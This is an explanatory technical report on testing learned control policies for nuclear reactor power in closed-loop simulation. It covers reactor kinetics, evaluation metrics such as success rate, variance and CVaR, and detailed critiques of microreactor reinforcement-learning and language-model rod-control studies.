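# Testing learned control policies for nuclear reactors in closed-loop simulation: what the results show about safety and what they cannot

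## What does a reactor power controller do, and what is a closed-loop test?

A reactor power controller moves neutron-absorbing material into or out of a nuclear reactor's core so that the reactor produces a requested amount of power. In today's power plants, human operators and conventional automatic equipment share that work. Researchers have also trained AI systems to choose the movements, and they test these systems mostly in simulation. A computer model of a reactor takes in the AI system's commands and calculates how the power responds, and the researchers compare the result with the requested power. A control policy is a rule that turns the requested power and any available measurements into commands for the equipment. Engineers write most control policies by hand, but a learned policy comes from a program that fits the rule to data.

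Operators want more automation partly for load-following, which means raising and lowering a reactor's output as demand or the supply of wind and solar power changes. They also want to reduce costs. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) argue that autonomous control would reduce staffing costs at microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory and carry by truck. Each one sells little power, so the wages of an on-site crew are high relative to its revenue. Vendors also plan to put many small reactors in remote places, where, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Purdue’s research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025), digital control would let staff run them from a distance.

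Commercial plants in the United States currently use AI mainly to find and handle documents. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that vendors had offered AI tools to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and that most had accepted, according to extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The best known, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, uses industry records to answer plain-language questions and searches reports of past events at plants, according to its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026). *Spectrum* says that it and its main rival "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". A partnership that Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia announced in February 2026 would go further, covering the operation of reactors as well as their design and licensing, with humans in the loop, according to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia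 in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026). For now, the evidence on learned power control comes from research groups.

### Reactivity and delayed neutrons

A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases heat and two or three new neutrons, and some of those go on to split other nuclei. Physicists write k for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At k = 1 the reactor is critical and its power holds steady. Above 1 the power grows, and below 1 it falls. Since a controller works with very small departures from 1, engineers use a quantity called reactivity,

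ρ = (k − 1)/k,

and count it in pcm (per cent mille), where 1 pcm is one hundred-thousandth. A reactivity of +50 pcm therefore means that k is about 1.0005.

That small change matters because neutron generations are short. Tunkle and colleagues simulate the Holos-Quad, a 22-megawatt gas-cooled microreactor design, in which one generation takes 1.68 milliseconds. If every neutron appeared at the instant of fission, a reactivity of +50 pcm would double the power every 2.3 seconds and multiply it more than fifty million times in a minute. The growth would be even faster in ordinary water-cooled reactors, where a generation lasts tens of microseconds. Motor-driven control rods could not control a reactor whose power rose this quickly.

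Reactors are controllable because a small minority of neutrons arrive late. Some fragments of split nuclei, called precursors, release a neutron only when they decay, after a delay that ranges from a fraction of a second to a minute or more. In the Holos-Quad model these delayed neutrons make up 480 of every 100,000, or 480 pcm. The standard description of how the power then behaves is a pair of formulas known as the point-kinetics equations:

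dn/dt = [(ρ − β)/Λ] n + Σᵢ (βᵢ/Λ) Cᵢ

dCᵢ/dt = λᵢ n − λᵢ Cᵢ, for i = 1 to 6

Here t is time, ρ is the reactivity, Λ is the neutron generation time, and n is the number of neutrons in the core relative to its starting value. Fission power is proportional to n. Physicists sort the precursors into six groups by how fast they decay. For group i, Cᵢ is the amount relative to its starting value, λᵢ is the fraction that decays per second, and βᵢ is the share of all neutrons that come from the group. The six shares add up to β, the total delayed fraction. The word "point" refers to the equations' main simplification, which is to treat the core as a single spot and ignore differences between its regions.

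In the first equation, the bracket is negative as long as ρ is smaller than β. The prompt neutrons alone then cannot sustain the reaction, and neutrons from the slowly decaying precursors make up the shortfall.

If a steady reactor receives a sudden +50 pcm of reactivity and all temperatures stay fixed, the equations with the Holos-Quad values give a power rise of about 12% in the first second, as the prompt neutrons respond. After that, the precursors limit how fast power rises. Power is 37% above its starting value at ten seconds and 2.6 times its starting value after a minute, and it eventually doubles every 58 seconds. That is about twenty-five times slower than the 2.3-second doubling in the all-prompt case, and slow enough for a motor or a person to act.

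The protection ends abruptly when ρ reaches β, which is +480 pcm in this design. At that point, called prompt criticality, prompt neutrons alone sustain the chain reaction, and the power runs away on the timescale of neutron generations. The +50 pcm step was roughly a tenth of the reactivity needed to reach prompt criticality.

### Temperature and xenon

Temperatures do not stay fixed, and in most designs this helps. Tunkle and colleagues write the total reactivity as a sum, which with slightly simplified symbols reads

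ρ = ρ_c + α_f ΔT_f + α_m ΔT_m + α_c ΔT_c − ρ_X.

ρ_c is the reactivity that the controller adds or removes by moving absorber. ΔT_f, ΔT_m and ΔT_c are the temperature changes of the fuel, the moderator (the material that slows the neutrons, here graphite) and the coolant, and each α is the change in reactivity per degree. The last term, ρ_X, is the reactivity that xenon removes.

For the Holos-Quad, the fuel coefficient is −2.875 pcm per degree, the moderator coefficient is −3.696 and the coolant coefficient is zero. If the fuel and graphite warm together by 7.6 degrees, they therefore cancel the +50 pcm. With the heat capacities in the model, that warming takes about as much surplus heat as the reactor makes in seven or eight seconds at full power. After a step that begins near full power, the power would probably settle at a new, higher level in about half a minute instead of doubling indefinitely.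 At very low power the core barely warms, so warming offsets much less of the same step.

Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly, affects reactivity over hours. Most of it forms when another fission product, iodine-135, decays with a half-life of 6.7 hours. It disappears by absorbing a neutron or by its own decay, with a half-life of 9.2 hours. After an operator reduces power, the iodine already present keeps decaying into xenon, while fewer neutrons are available to remove it. The xenon accumulates and reactivity falls, so the controller has to withdraw absorber to hold the power steady, then reinsert it later as the excess xenon decays. A simulated run lasting a few minutes will include almost none of this process.

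### Rods, drums and the protection system

Most operating plants control reactivity with rods of absorbing material that slide in and out along the length of the core. A large core has dozens of them, and the control equipment moves them in groups called rod banks. The Holos-Quad design uses control drums instead: eight cylinders near the edge of the core, each with a layer of boron carbide on one side. Turning that side towards the core absorbs more neutrons, and turning it away absorbs fewer. Tunkle and colleagues approximate the reactivity that a drum adds as

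ρ_d(θ) = (ρ_max/2)(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle of rotation from the fully absorbing position and ρ_max, 511 pcm in their model, is the reactivity that a half-turn adds. In the middle of its travel one degree adds about 4.5 pcm, so the +50 pcm step corresponds to a turn of some eleven degrees. Near either end one degree adds almost nothing. Rods behave in a similar way, with more effect per centimetre around the middle of the core than at the ends. The same command can thus have a large or a small effect depending on where the equipment starts, and a learned policy has to pick this up from its data.

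The control system keeps the power at the requested level in normal operation. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement approaches a safety limit. In the Holos-Quad design, the drums control the power in normal operation, and shutdown rods in the centre of the core are reserved for emergencies. Safety regulations require some separation between the two systems because a controller that overshoots may cause an accident if the protection system fails. If the protection system works, the plant loses a day of production.

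A 2026 experiment on a real reactor kept control and protection separate. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how the laboratory and two universities remotely adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University. They began with a conventional digital control loop and then added a learned model. The reactor's safety systems retained full control throughout. The rest of this report discusses learned policies as part of the control system, and no controller's score measures how reliable the protection system is.

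### Conventional controllers

The standard automatic controller in industry is the proportional–integral–derivative controller, or PID. It works from the error e, the requested power minus the measured power, and computes its command u as

u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt.

The first term is proportional to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so a small but persistent shortfall, such as one caused by xenon building up, eventually produces a correction. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the approach to the target. An engineer chooses the three constants K_p, K_i and K_d. The controller contains no model of the reactor, so it needs little computation and is easy to analyse, but constants that suit one power level or drum position may make it respond sluggishly or oscillate at another. Tunkle and colleagues note that Canada's large CANDU reactors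 already regulate their power with a similar system, made up of many proportional controllers.

Model-predictive control adds a mathematical model of the reactor. At each step, the controller takes the latest measurements, uses the model to predict what various sequences of movements would do over the next seconds or minutes, and picks the best sequence that respects stated limits, for example on drum speed. It carries out only the first movement, then measures again and repeats the calculation. This lets the controller anticipate, but the model has to be both accurate and fast enough to run many times between commands. Tunkle and colleagues mention a learned controller for commercial cooling systems whose developers had ruled out model-predictive control because physics models of large buildings were impractical. For microreactors, model-predictive control looks like a serious competitor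 to learned policies. Particle.news' *Physics-Based Controller Enables Autonomous Load Following in Microreactor Simulations*, an aggregator's summary of a University of Michigan-led paper, reports a tracking error within 0.234% for simulated power ramps of 20% per minute. A learned policy has to beat such figures, or match them at lower cost, before anyone has a reason to prefer it.

### How a program learns a control policy

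In supervised training, the program learns from worked examples. Researchers run a simulator many times with different starting states and commands, and record the power each run reached. They then give the program the starting state and the final power, as if that power had been requested, and the program has to produce the command that led to it. A training algorithm compares the program's answer with the recorded command and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the difference, over many thousands of examples. The examples can also come from another controller. In the early 1990s, researchers trained neural networks on the output of a model-predictive controller to regulate temperature in a simulated reactor.

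Supervised training is quick, and the simulator can generate all the data before training starts. But the algorithm measures errors in the command rather than in the power, which is what the operator cares about. A small mistake in a drum's angle changes the power far more near the middle of the drum's travel than near the end, yet a plain comparison of angles treats both mistakes the same. Two different combinations of bank movements may also reach the same power, and a program that averages them may produce a combination that does not.

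Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy receives the state of a simulated reactor and issues a command. The simulator then advances one time step, and a formula written by the researchers computes a reward, which is higher when the power is closer to the requested level. This repeats until the run ends. The commands are poor at first, but over many runs the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Tunkle and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that limits how much any single update can change the policy to keep learning stable. They trained on ten simulated reactors in parallel and kept the version of the policy with the highest average reward.

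Here the score depends on what the reactor does, which avoids the mismatch between angles and power. However, training needs an enormous amount of simulated experience. A detailed three-dimensional reactor model is too slow to supply it, so researchers generally train on simplified models such as point kinetics. The policy therefore learns to control the simplified model. It also learns whatever behaviour the reward formula scores highly, so if the formula doesn't penalise a brief overshoot, nothing in the training discourages one.

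### One power reduction, run two ways

In control engineering, a loop is closed when measurements of the machine flow back to the controller and influence its next command. Papers on learned reactor control use "closed-loop simulation" more loosely, for any test in which a simulator carries out the policy's commands and shows their effects. This includes single-shot tests, in which the policy issues one command, the simulator runs to the end, and only the final result is evaluated. It also includes feedback tests, in which the policy repeatedly receives the reactor's state during the run and can adjust its commands each time.

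Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator wants to lower power from 100% to 80%. Once temperatures have settled, power falls by one percentage point for every 5 pcm of reactivity that the control drums remove, so the drums must remove 100 pcm. The policy has learned this relationship correctly, but the drums in this reactor have 10% less effect than in the training data, so a command that should remove 100 pcm removes only 90.

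| Stage of the run | Power, single-shot test | Power, feedback test |
|---|---|---|
| After the first command | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| After a first correction | no correction, 82.0% | 80.2% |
| After a second correction | no correction, 82.0% | 80.02% |
| Hours later, after xenon has removed a further 25 pcm | 77.0% | about 80% |

The error reported for the single-shot run depends on when the simulation stops. The power ends 2.5% above the requested level if the simulation stops early and 3.75% below it if the simulation continues until the xenon has built up. In the feedback test, the policy overestimates the drums' effect by the same amount, but it can correct the power using measurements. When the measured power is 82%, it orders 10 pcm more reactivity, the drums deliver 9, and it orders 1 more. Each correction cuts the error to a tenth, without the policy having to account for the weak drums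 or the xenon. A single-shot test is therefore a harder test of what a policy has learned about the reactor, while a feedback test is closer to how a controller would really work.

Feedback can fail in ways that a single-shot test cannot reveal. If the power gauge reads 3% low, a policy aiming for 80% power will steer the reactor to about 82.5%. This error does not appear in a simulation that gives the policy the exact power. Tunkle and colleagues added random noise to the measurements in some of their tests, which is an improvement but does not reproduce the effect of a biased gauge, because random noise averages out. The power can also overshoot and begin to oscillate if the policy makes another correction before the core has finished responding to the last one. Finally, a feedback policy issues hundreds of commands instead of one, and each acts on the state that earlier commands produced,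 so a series of slightly unusual commands can move the reactor into conditions absent from the training data.

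## What do the success rate and the variance across scenarios measure?

A single-shot test produces one number per scenario, the terminal power error, which is the gap between the final power and the requested power. The success rate and the variance summarise these errors across scenarios. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports both for 2,000 simulated power changes in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of nuclear plant. A team led by the University of Illinois ran the study. In each scenario, a small language model, which is a program that writes text, issued one command for two rod banks, and a simulator called KOMODO carried it out and returned the final power. The final power was within 5% of the requested power in 1,947 of the 2,000 runs, or 97.4%. The paper also reports that the variance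 of the error was about 500 times smaller for a version of the model trained on 100,000 examples than for one trained on 1,000, but this figure does not fit the study's other numbers.

Lee and colleagues compute the error of a run as

ε = |P_achieved − P_target| / P_target × 100%.

The absolute value removes the sign, so a reactor that ends 4% above the requested power scores the same as one that ends 4% below it, even though only the first puts extra heat into the fuel. Dividing by the requested power makes the tolerance wider for high requests than for low ones. For example, ±5% allows a deviation of 2.5% of the starting power when the request is half the starting power, and 7.5% when the request is one and a half times the starting power.

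The success rate is the share of runs whose error lies within a chosen tolerance, and changing the tolerance can change which policy ranks higher. Lee and colleagues also trained a second version of their model on two different starting positions of the rods. In runs from the original starting position, the main version, trained on 100,000 examples, finished within ±1% in 92.0% of runs, compared with 67.3% for the second version. Within ±5%, the second version did better, with 99.6% against 97.4%. Within ±10%, the main version led again, with 100% against 99.9%. The tolerance ought to be based on a physical limit in the plant, because which policy is more reliable depends on how large an error has to be before it matters.

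### Mean, variance, quantile and the average of the worst runs

For N runs with errors e₁ to e_N, the mean and the variance are

ē = (e₁ + … + e_N) / N

Var = [(e₁ − ē)² + … + (e_N − ē)²] / N.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its unit is percent squared. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical spread in percent. A 500-fold fall in variance is therefore about a 22-fold fall in standard deviation.

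The q-quantile, Q_q, is the smallest error that at least a fraction q of the runs do not exceed. The median is the 50% quantile, and the 99th percentile is the 99% quantile. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level q, a measure from finance, is the average error over the worst 1 − q of the runs, so the CVaR at 99% is the average error over the worst 1% of runs.

Three invented policies, each with ten runs, show how these measures come apart.

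| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | five runs at 0%, five at 5% | nine runs at 0%, one at 8% | ten runs at 6% |
| Mean | 2.5% | 0.8% | 6% |
| Variance | 6.25 | 5.76 | 0 |
| Success rate at ±5% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 90th percentile | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| CVaR at 90% | 5% | 8% | 6% |

Policy B has a lower mean and variance than policy A, but one of B's runs falls outside the tolerance and none of A's do. B's 90th percentile is zero because the one bad run lies just beyond it. Only the CVaR reflects that run. Policy C has zero variance but never succeeds, because its error is the same size in every run and always outside the tolerance. The variance of absolute errors also ignores whether the power was too high or too low. If five of C's runs ended 6% high and five ended 6% low, this variance would still be zero, even though the achieved power would differ by 12 percentage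 points between the high and low runs.

The Illinois results resemble policy B's pattern. Lee and colleagues compare their model with a simple formula that moves the rods in proportion to the requested change, and report a 16-fold reduction in the 95th-percentile error, from about 22% to 1.3%. The model's error exceeds 5% in only 2.65% of runs, too few to raise the 95th percentile. At the 99th percentile, the model's error is 7.22%. The formula's must lie between its 95th percentile and its maximum of 25.59%, so the reduction there is roughly threefold. The published figures imply that the model's CVaR at 95% is between 3.5% and 6.7%, several times its 95th-percentile error.

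### Recalculating the 500-fold reduction

Lee and colleagues report a variance of about 250 for the version trained on 1,000 examples and about 0.5 for the version trained on 100,000. Their other figures for the second version are enough to check the 0.5. That version had a mean error of 0.61%, and 53 of its runs missed by more than 5%. The 99th-percentile error was 7.22%, so about 20 of those 53 runs missed by at least that much.

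To find the smallest variance that fits, place every run as close to the mean as the figures permit. That puts 20 runs at 7.22% and the other 33 misses at 5%. The remaining 1,947 runs then have to average 0.47% to keep the overall mean at 0.61%, and their spread is smallest if they all sit exactly there. The result is

Var ≥ [20 × (7.22 − 0.61)² + 33 × (5 − 0.61)² + 1,947 × (0.47 − 0.61)²] / 2,000

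≈ (874 + 636 + 39) / 2,000 ≈ 0.77.

Dividing 250 by 0.77 gives a ratio of at most about 320. Adding the reported median of 0.31% and the 92% of runs within ±1% as constraints raises the minimum variance to about 0.81 and lowers the maximum ratio to about 310. Computing the variance from signed errors would not explain the 0.5, because the same lower bound applies. A variance near 0.5 would be possible if all 53 misses were barely above 5%, but then the 99th percentile would also be close to 5%.

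The variance of 250 also looks doubtful. For the version trained on 1,000 examples, the study reports a mean error of 10.05%, a 95th percentile of about 40% and a worst case of about 50%, with 36.9% of runs within ±5% and 61.5% within ±10%. No set of errors that matches those figures has a variance above about 210. This upper limit is less certain than the lower limit of 0.77 because the percentile and the worst case are round numbers. If both limits hold, the ratio is at most about 270.

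The mean error still fell about 16-fold, and the number of severe excursions (runs that ended more than 10% from the request) fell from 771 to zero. Only 53 runs missed, but in the smallest-variance arrangement they account for 97% of the remaining variance.

Less excusably, Lee and colleagues write that the worst-case error falls to "under 2%" with 100,000 examples. That is impossible, because 53 runs had errors above 5% and the 99th percentile was 7.22%. Since no run exceeded 10%, the true worst case lies between 7.22% and 10%. A later table lists maximum errors for the version trained on two starting positions but has only a dash for the main version.

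### Where the 53 misses fall

The misses were concentrated in commands that moved both rod banks at the same time and in requests for small power changes. Of the 75 commands that moved both banks, 52 missed the ±5% tolerance. The success rate was 86% for requested changes below 10% of starting power and 100% for all larger changes. If those percentages are right, the test included about 380 small requests.

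The overall success rate of 97.4% is an average, so it depends on the mix of requests in the test. If small requests made up four-fifths of the requests in service, the same policy would succeed about 89% of the time. Lee and colleagues do not claim that their test mix matches an operational profile, which is the range of conditions a controller meets in service and how often each occurs.

The paper describes the two-bank commands as a specialised tool that the model uses when it "recognizes" that a simpler movement will not work. This is hard to believe given which requests were missed. At least 52 of the 75 two-bank commands went to small requests, which need the least reactivity, and moving a single bank succeeded on nearly all the other small requests.

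Lee and colleagues attribute the fragility of two-bank commands to small errors in timing and speed. Another cause may be that the two banks' effects can nearly cancel. Bank 1 starts fully withdrawn and can only go in, while bank 2 starts partway in and can move either way. If bank 1 removes 300 pcm of reactivity and bank 2 adds 280, the net change is only 20 pcm, but a 5% error in bank 1's effect shifts it by 15 pcm. The training data would include such pairs of movements among its examples of small power changes, and a program could learn to produce them without learning to balance them precisely.

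The study gives two incompatible accounts of the single-bank commands. In its failure analysis, every command that moved only one bank or moved the banks one after the other succeeded. The remaining commands account for 52 misses, one short of the total. In its discussion, the success rates are 99.5% for bank 2 alone and 97% for bank 1 alone. The model used these commands about 1,520 and 400 times respectively, so the rates imply about 20 more misses, for a total of about 72. The first account is off by one miss and the second by nearly 20, so the first is probably closer to the raw data.

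Misses clustered in a recognisable region are easier to guard against than misses scattered at random. A check that rejected simultaneous two-bank commands would have caught nearly all of these, but anyone who added it would need to test it on new scenarios, because the idea came from this set. Until then, an operator who repeats a request in the weak region should expect repeated misses, regardless of the average success rate.

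### The score for doing nothing

Some requests are so close to the starting power that a controller passes without moving anything. With the starting power set to 1 and no movement, the achieved power stays at 1, and the error is |1 − T| / T for a target T. This is at most 5% when

1/1.05 ≤ T ≤ 1/0.95,

which means any target between about 95.2% and 105.3% of the starting power. At the ±10% tolerance the range widens to between 90.9% and 111.1%, which covers almost the whole category of small requests.

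Lee and colleagues report no do-nothing baseline and do not say how the targets are distributed within the small category. If they are spread evenly, a controller that did nothing would pass about half of the small requests at ±5%. The version trained on 1,000 examples, which the team rightly describes as unreliable, scored 50.1% on them. On that assumption, it did about as well on small changes as doing nothing.

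Leaving the rods alone would meet roughly half of the small requests. The main version's 86% is clearly better, but the informative part of the score is how the policy did on the other half, and whether it missed any requests that would have been met without a command. A miss on a target between 95.2% and 105.3% would mean that the command left the reactor further from the request than no command would have. The published totals do not show whether this happened. The absence of severe excursions is also less impressive for small requests, since leaving the rods alone would avoid an error above 10% in about 95% of them if the targets are evenly spread.

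The baselines that the study does include support the same conclusion. One of them sorts requests into six categories, by size and direction, and multiplies the requested change by a fixed number for each category. It succeeded in 75.8% of runs overall, and most of its failures came in large power reductions, where it succeeded in only 16.9% of runs. Only one other category fell short of 100%, so this simple method had a perfect score in at least one of the two small-change categories. All of the language model's misses were in small changes.

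### What happens before the end of the run

Lee and colleagues used KOMODO to take in a command, calculate the whole transient and return the power at a fixed time. They kept only that power and identifying data from each run. A reactor that has settled at 80% therefore gets the same score as one that is passing through 80% at that time on its way down.

The end-point score also doesn't reflect how fast the rods move. Each command specifies where a rod bank should stop, when it should start and how fast it should travel. Once temperatures have settled, the final power depends mainly on where the rods stop, but their speed determines how the power changes before then. The +50 pcm step in the microreactor example earlier raised the power by 12% in the first second, before the core had time to warm. A motor that added the same reactivity over several minutes would cause no such jump, yet both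 runs could score a perfect zero in an end-point test. Fast withdrawal can push the power above its final level until the fuel heats up, and in a real plant the protection system might shut the reactor down at the peak.

A rapid increase in power can strain the metal tubes that hold nuclear fuel, even without an overshoot, because the ceramic fuel pellets inside heat quickly and expand against the tubes. Operators therefore limit how fast power may rise, especially after a long period at reduced power.

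Total power also leaves out where in the core the heat appears. Rods that enter from the top suppress the reaction there and shift power towards the bottom. Engineers track this shift with the axial offset,

AO = (P_top − P_bottom) / (P_top + P_bottom),

where P_top and P_bottom are the power of the upper and lower halves of the core. A core can deliver 95% of its former power while some of its fuel makes more heat than before. What protects the fuel is the margin at its hottest point, for instance the distance from the heat flow at which a film of steam would cover a fuel rod and insulate it from the cooling water.

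One of the study's main ideas is that many different rod movements can reach the same power. Lee and colleagues count any of them as admissible if it respects the limits on the rods' movement and ends within tolerance. But movements that produce the same total power can differ in axial offset and fuel margin, and some might be unacceptable for those reasons. KOMODO calculates the neutrons in each region of the core, so the calculation does involve a power distribution, but the study did not score it. They list axial offset, thermal margin and xenon among the objectives they left for later work.

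Xenon can build up in one half of the core while it burns away in the other, making power swing slowly between top and bottom over many hours. In *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control*, Park lists both suppressing these oscillations and tracking power accurately as requirements for small reactors that follow demand. A controller could meet every power request while making the oscillations larger.

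Whole-trajectory scoring replaces the question "where did the power end up?" with a set of limits that must hold throughout the run. For each quantity x that has an upper limit L, such as total power, rate of rise or local heat output, the run passes only if

max over t of x(t) ≤ L.

The same rule applies to the lowest value a margin reaches anywhere in the core during the run. The terminal error is still a useful measure of accuracy, but a run that crosses a limit fails even if its terminal error is small.

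### Variation between scenarios and variation between repeats

Lee and colleagues calculate the variance from the errors in 2,000 different scenarios, each run once, so it measures how unevenly the policy performs across requests. They describe the fall in variance as a "systemic reduction in policy unpredictability", but unpredictability is how much the results would vary if the same request were repeated.

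A standard identity separates the two. If m_s is the average error over many repeats of scenario s, and v_s is the variance over those repeats, then

total variance = (variance of m_s between scenarios) + (average of v_s).

A single run per scenario can't show how much of the total variance comes from each term. Suppose one policy always fails the same 50 scenarios out of 2,000, and another has a one in forty chance of failing any scenario. Both will score about 97.5% and can have the same variance. The first policy needs a rule that keeps it out of those 50 scenarios. No such rule can prevent the second policy's failures, so the only defence is to check each command before the rods move.

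Repeats can differ because a language model produces its answer piece by piece and normally picks each piece at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, unless users set it to always take the most likely one. Lee and colleagues describe their model as sampling its commands at random in this way. KOMODO is deterministic, so the same command always gives the same result, but the model may issue a different command on each repeat.

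Training also introduces variation because it involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which engineers fix with a number called a seed. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds can behave differently, especially in rare situations. The study reports one model for each amount of training data, but its version with two starting positions hints at how much can change. In 2,000 runs from the original position, that version issued 2 simultaneous two-bank commands, compared with 75 for the main version, and missed the ±5% tolerance about 8 times instead of 53. The two versions had different training data and different inputs, so chance may have had little to do with the change. Still, simultaneous two-bank commands were behind nearly all of the main version's failures, and they almost vanished on retraining. With one model per condition, it is impossible to say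 whether a new seed alone would have had the same effect.

Sensor noise did not affect the KOMODO runs because the model received the exact starting power. In feedback tests, noise enters at every step. Tunkle and colleagues added noise to some of their microreactor runs, which addresses this source of variance but none of the others. Measuring the effect of each source requires repeated runs that vary that source, whether it is sensor noise, the seed or the scenario.

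### What a fuller report would contain

The most useful addition would be a file with one row per run, giving the request, the command, the achieved power with its sign, and the seed. Readers could then calculate the variance and the worst case, count the misses by request size and rod movement, and resolve the contradictions above. Lee and colleagues have published their code, including the programs that run the test, so others could produce such a file.

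The report would give the success rate, the maximum error and the CVaR at a stated level, both overall and for each category of request. It would also include a do-nothing controller's scores on the same scenarios. It would state the number of runs in each category, because a perfect score on 40 requests is weaker evidence than a perfect score on 800.

Training the main version took only six hours on one consumer graphics card, so training five versions with different seeds would take 30 hours. Running each version on the same 2,000 scenarios, with ten sampled commands per scenario, would need 100,000 simulations, as many as the team ran to create its largest training set. This would separate variation between scenarios from variation between seeds and between sampled commands.

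The paper reports that KOMODO exposes no plant state during a transient. Scoring the whole trajectory would therefore require altering the simulator to record power, its distribution and the fuel's condition at every time step, or moving the test to a simulator that already records them.

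## What do tests show when the policy receives continuous feedback?

With continuous feedback, learned policies follow short simulated power changes closely, often with smaller average errors than a PID controller. They do worse over several hours, and far worse when demand changes in ways missing from the training data. Most published tests cover too few load profiles to estimate how often a policy fails.

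### One command for all eight drums

Tunkle and colleagues tested their microreactor policies on the point-kinetics model with temperature and xenon feedback. In the simplest version, the policy receives four numbers once a second: the measured power, the power measured one second earlier, the power requested for the next second, and the angle of the drums. It returns a drum speed of at most 0.5 degrees per second, and all eight drums turn together. The reward for each step is

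r = 2 − |p − p*|,

where p is the measured power after the step and p* is the requested power, both in percent of full power. The constant 2 rewards the policy for keeping the run going, because a training run stops early if the error exceeds 5% or the drums reach the end of their travel.

The team trained the policy on a single 200-second profile, in which the requested power falls from 100% to 55% and then rises to 80%. They then tested it on three other profiles, all starting from steady full power. One has steeper ramps, one goes down to 30% power, and one lasts 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours). They tuned the PID baseline with two optimisation programs, which searched for the constants that gave the smallest total error on the training profile.

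| Controller | Mean error, steep ramps | Mean error, low power | Mean error, long run | Drum travel, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.37% | 0.60% | 0.0064% | 97° |
| One policy, one shared command | 0.15% | 0.23% | 0.26% | 97° |
| One policy, eight commands | 0.13% | 0.21% | 2.22% | 2,471° |
| The same, with a penalty for uneven movement | 0.15% | 0.24% | 0.68% | 352° |
| Eight copies of one policy | 0.39% | 0.46% | 0.19% | 96° |

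On both short profiles, the policy with one shared command had less than half the PID controller's mean error, with about the same drum movement. Both controllers were tuned on the same profile, but only the policy received the drum angle. The effect of one degree of rotation depends on that angle, and Tunkle and colleagues suggest that having this information may explain the policy's lead at low power. A PID controller can also use the angle if its constants are adjusted to match, a standard technique called gain scheduling. The study did not test a gain-scheduled PID controller, so some of the policy's lead may come from the extra measurement rather than from learning.

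In the long run, the ranking reverses, and the policy's mean error is forty times the PID controller's. The PID controller removes almost all of a lasting error even though the tuning set its integral constant to zero, and the integral term is what normally removes such errors. It can do this because its command sets the drums' speed, which gives the proportional term the effect an integral term would normally have. A lasting error of 0.1% makes the proportional term turn the drums at 0.0078 degrees per second, or 28 degrees an hour, so they keep turning until the error has almost gone.

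Nothing in the learned policy forces it to do the same. It turned the drums in the right direction to offset xenon, but an error still built up whenever the requested power stayed constant for a long time. This is probably because xenon barely changes during a 200-second training run, so each power level went with roughly the same drum angle in training. If the policy relies on that pairing, it will stop the drums at slightly the wrong angle once xenon has shifted the correct one. Tunkle and colleagues consider the error acceptable because it stayed within 1%, and they note that the PID controller had the largest single error in the long simulation.

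These results come from three test scenarios and one trained policy, the best that the team found. Each of the 20,000 readings from the long simulation run depends on the ones before it, so they do not count as 20,000 independent tests.

### Separate commands for each drum

Moving the drums separately could even out differences in power across a core. Tunkle and colleagues trained policies to do this in three ways. The first policy issued eight commands, one for each drum. The second did the same but lost reward in proportion to the difference between its highest and lowest drum speeds. The third, which used multi-agent reinforcement learning, ran eight copies of one policy, each of which received the angle of its own drum and controlled only that drum.

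The first of these had the lowest error of any controller on both short profiles, but it did this by turning some drums to counteract others. On the steep ramps, its drums travelled 228 degrees, compared with 92 for the PID controller. In a real core, these opposing movements would leave one side producing more heat than the other. The policy scored well partly because the movements cancel in the simulator's point-kinetics model, which cannot represent this harm.

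Over five hours in the simulator, this habit made the drums drift apart until several were stuck at 0 or 180 degrees, leaving only a few to control the power. Training runs had stopped when drums reached those limits, so the policy had little or no practice at recovering from them. Such gradual drift is hard to catch in short tests because each command looks harmless on its own.

The version with the penalty also failed to learn to produce even movement, and its long-run mean error of 0.68% is misleading. Dividing the published total error by the mean gives a run of about 1,555 seconds, so the simulation ended after about 26 minutes instead of five and a half hours. The only stopping rule that Tunkle and colleagues list for tests is power above 110% of the full level. The run therefore probably ended because power exceeded that limit, which the mean error does not show.

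The eight copies of the policy moved their drums evenly because they issue the same commands when their drum angles are the same. Their error was close to the PID controller's on the steep ramps and lower at low power. In the study's only test of an equipment fault, the team locked one drum in place during a long run, and the other seven turned further to compensate. The model again did not include the most important consequence, how power would shift around the locked drum.

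An earlier study from the same Michigan group scores the balance of power across the core, but it has no feedback during a power change. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues, 2024) uses a 4-megawatt design inspired by Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor, with twelve drums in six pairs. The policy receives k and the share of power from each sixth of the core, then chooses an angle for each pair. It does this three times, for fuel that is new, two years old and four years old. The reward is higher when k is closer to 1 and the six shares are closer to equal.

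The test covers those three fuel states and has no conventional controller as a baseline. The better of two training algorithms reached values of k within 10 pcm of 1 and kept power in the most powerful sixth of the core within 0.3% of the average. However, those values come from a neural network that replaces a detailed neutron calculation and has an average error of about 80 pcm. Radaideh and colleagues report no detailed calculation at the chosen angles, and the real k there could easily differ from 1 by more than the 50 pcm step discussed earlier.

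### Noise and actuator wear

Tunkle and colleagues added random noise to the power readings, with a standard deviation of up to 5% of full power, and ran each noise level 50 times. As the noise increased, both the single policy and the eight copies soon had lower total errors than the PID controller, while moving the drums less.

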